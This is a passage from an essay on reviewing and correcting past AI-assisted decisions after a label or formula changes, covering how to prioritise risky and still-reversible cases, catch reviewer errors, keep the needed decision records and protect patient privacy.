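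Reviewers can make useful corrections much faster by starting with the riskiest cases. Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 cases look especially risky, that a fifth of their verdicts would change, and that 80% of those changes would come in time. Reviewing only these 300 would give 48 useful corrections, nearly a third of the total with a tenth of the work. The other 2,700 reviews would produce the remaining 102, about one for every 26 reviews.

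Reviewers can also save time by checking whether a decision can still be changed before they re-examine the verdict. If records show that half of the 3,000 decisions can no longer be changed, and those verdicts are as likely to be wrong as the others, reviewers can find all 150 useful corrections in 1,500 reviews. The most urgent cases are those about to become irreversible, like that of the woman in the Nashville study who was preparing for a double mastectomy. Reviewers should take these before cases where a month's delay makes no difference.

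Reviewers make mistakes as well. If they wrongly overturn 1% of the roughly 2,700 sound verdicts, about 27 of their 300 changes will make things worse. Having a second reviewer check each proposed change would add only 300 reviews, or 10%, and could catch many of these mistakes. That is probably worthwhile for a decision with serious consequences.

### The records a review needs

Working out what share of verdicts a revision affects is often the hardest part. A search can find every case that used the old label if the system looks up its answers in a table, but not if a model learned from the label during training. In that case, the developer could retrain the model on the revised labels, run both versions on the stored inputs, and send the cases on which they disagree to reviewers. Some disagreements would come from chance differences between training runs, so the developer should also compare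 two models trained on the same labels.

Either method requires the original input as well as the decision. American hospitals could correct waiting times because they had dated creatinine results. If they had recorded only that a patient "did not qualify", they could not have applied the new formula to past cases. The record of each AI decision needs to include the input, the output, the date, and the versions of the model and labels behind it. It also needs to show what people did in response, since a warning that a doctor ignored may need no correction.

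The organisation must also be able to find the person affected. This can conflict with privacy, because people may want a company to delete data such as medical images and personal messages. One compromise is for the hospital to keep the patient's identity and for the AI provider to keep a case number that only the hospital can match to a name. The provider can then send the hospital a list of doubtful cases without knowing whose they are.
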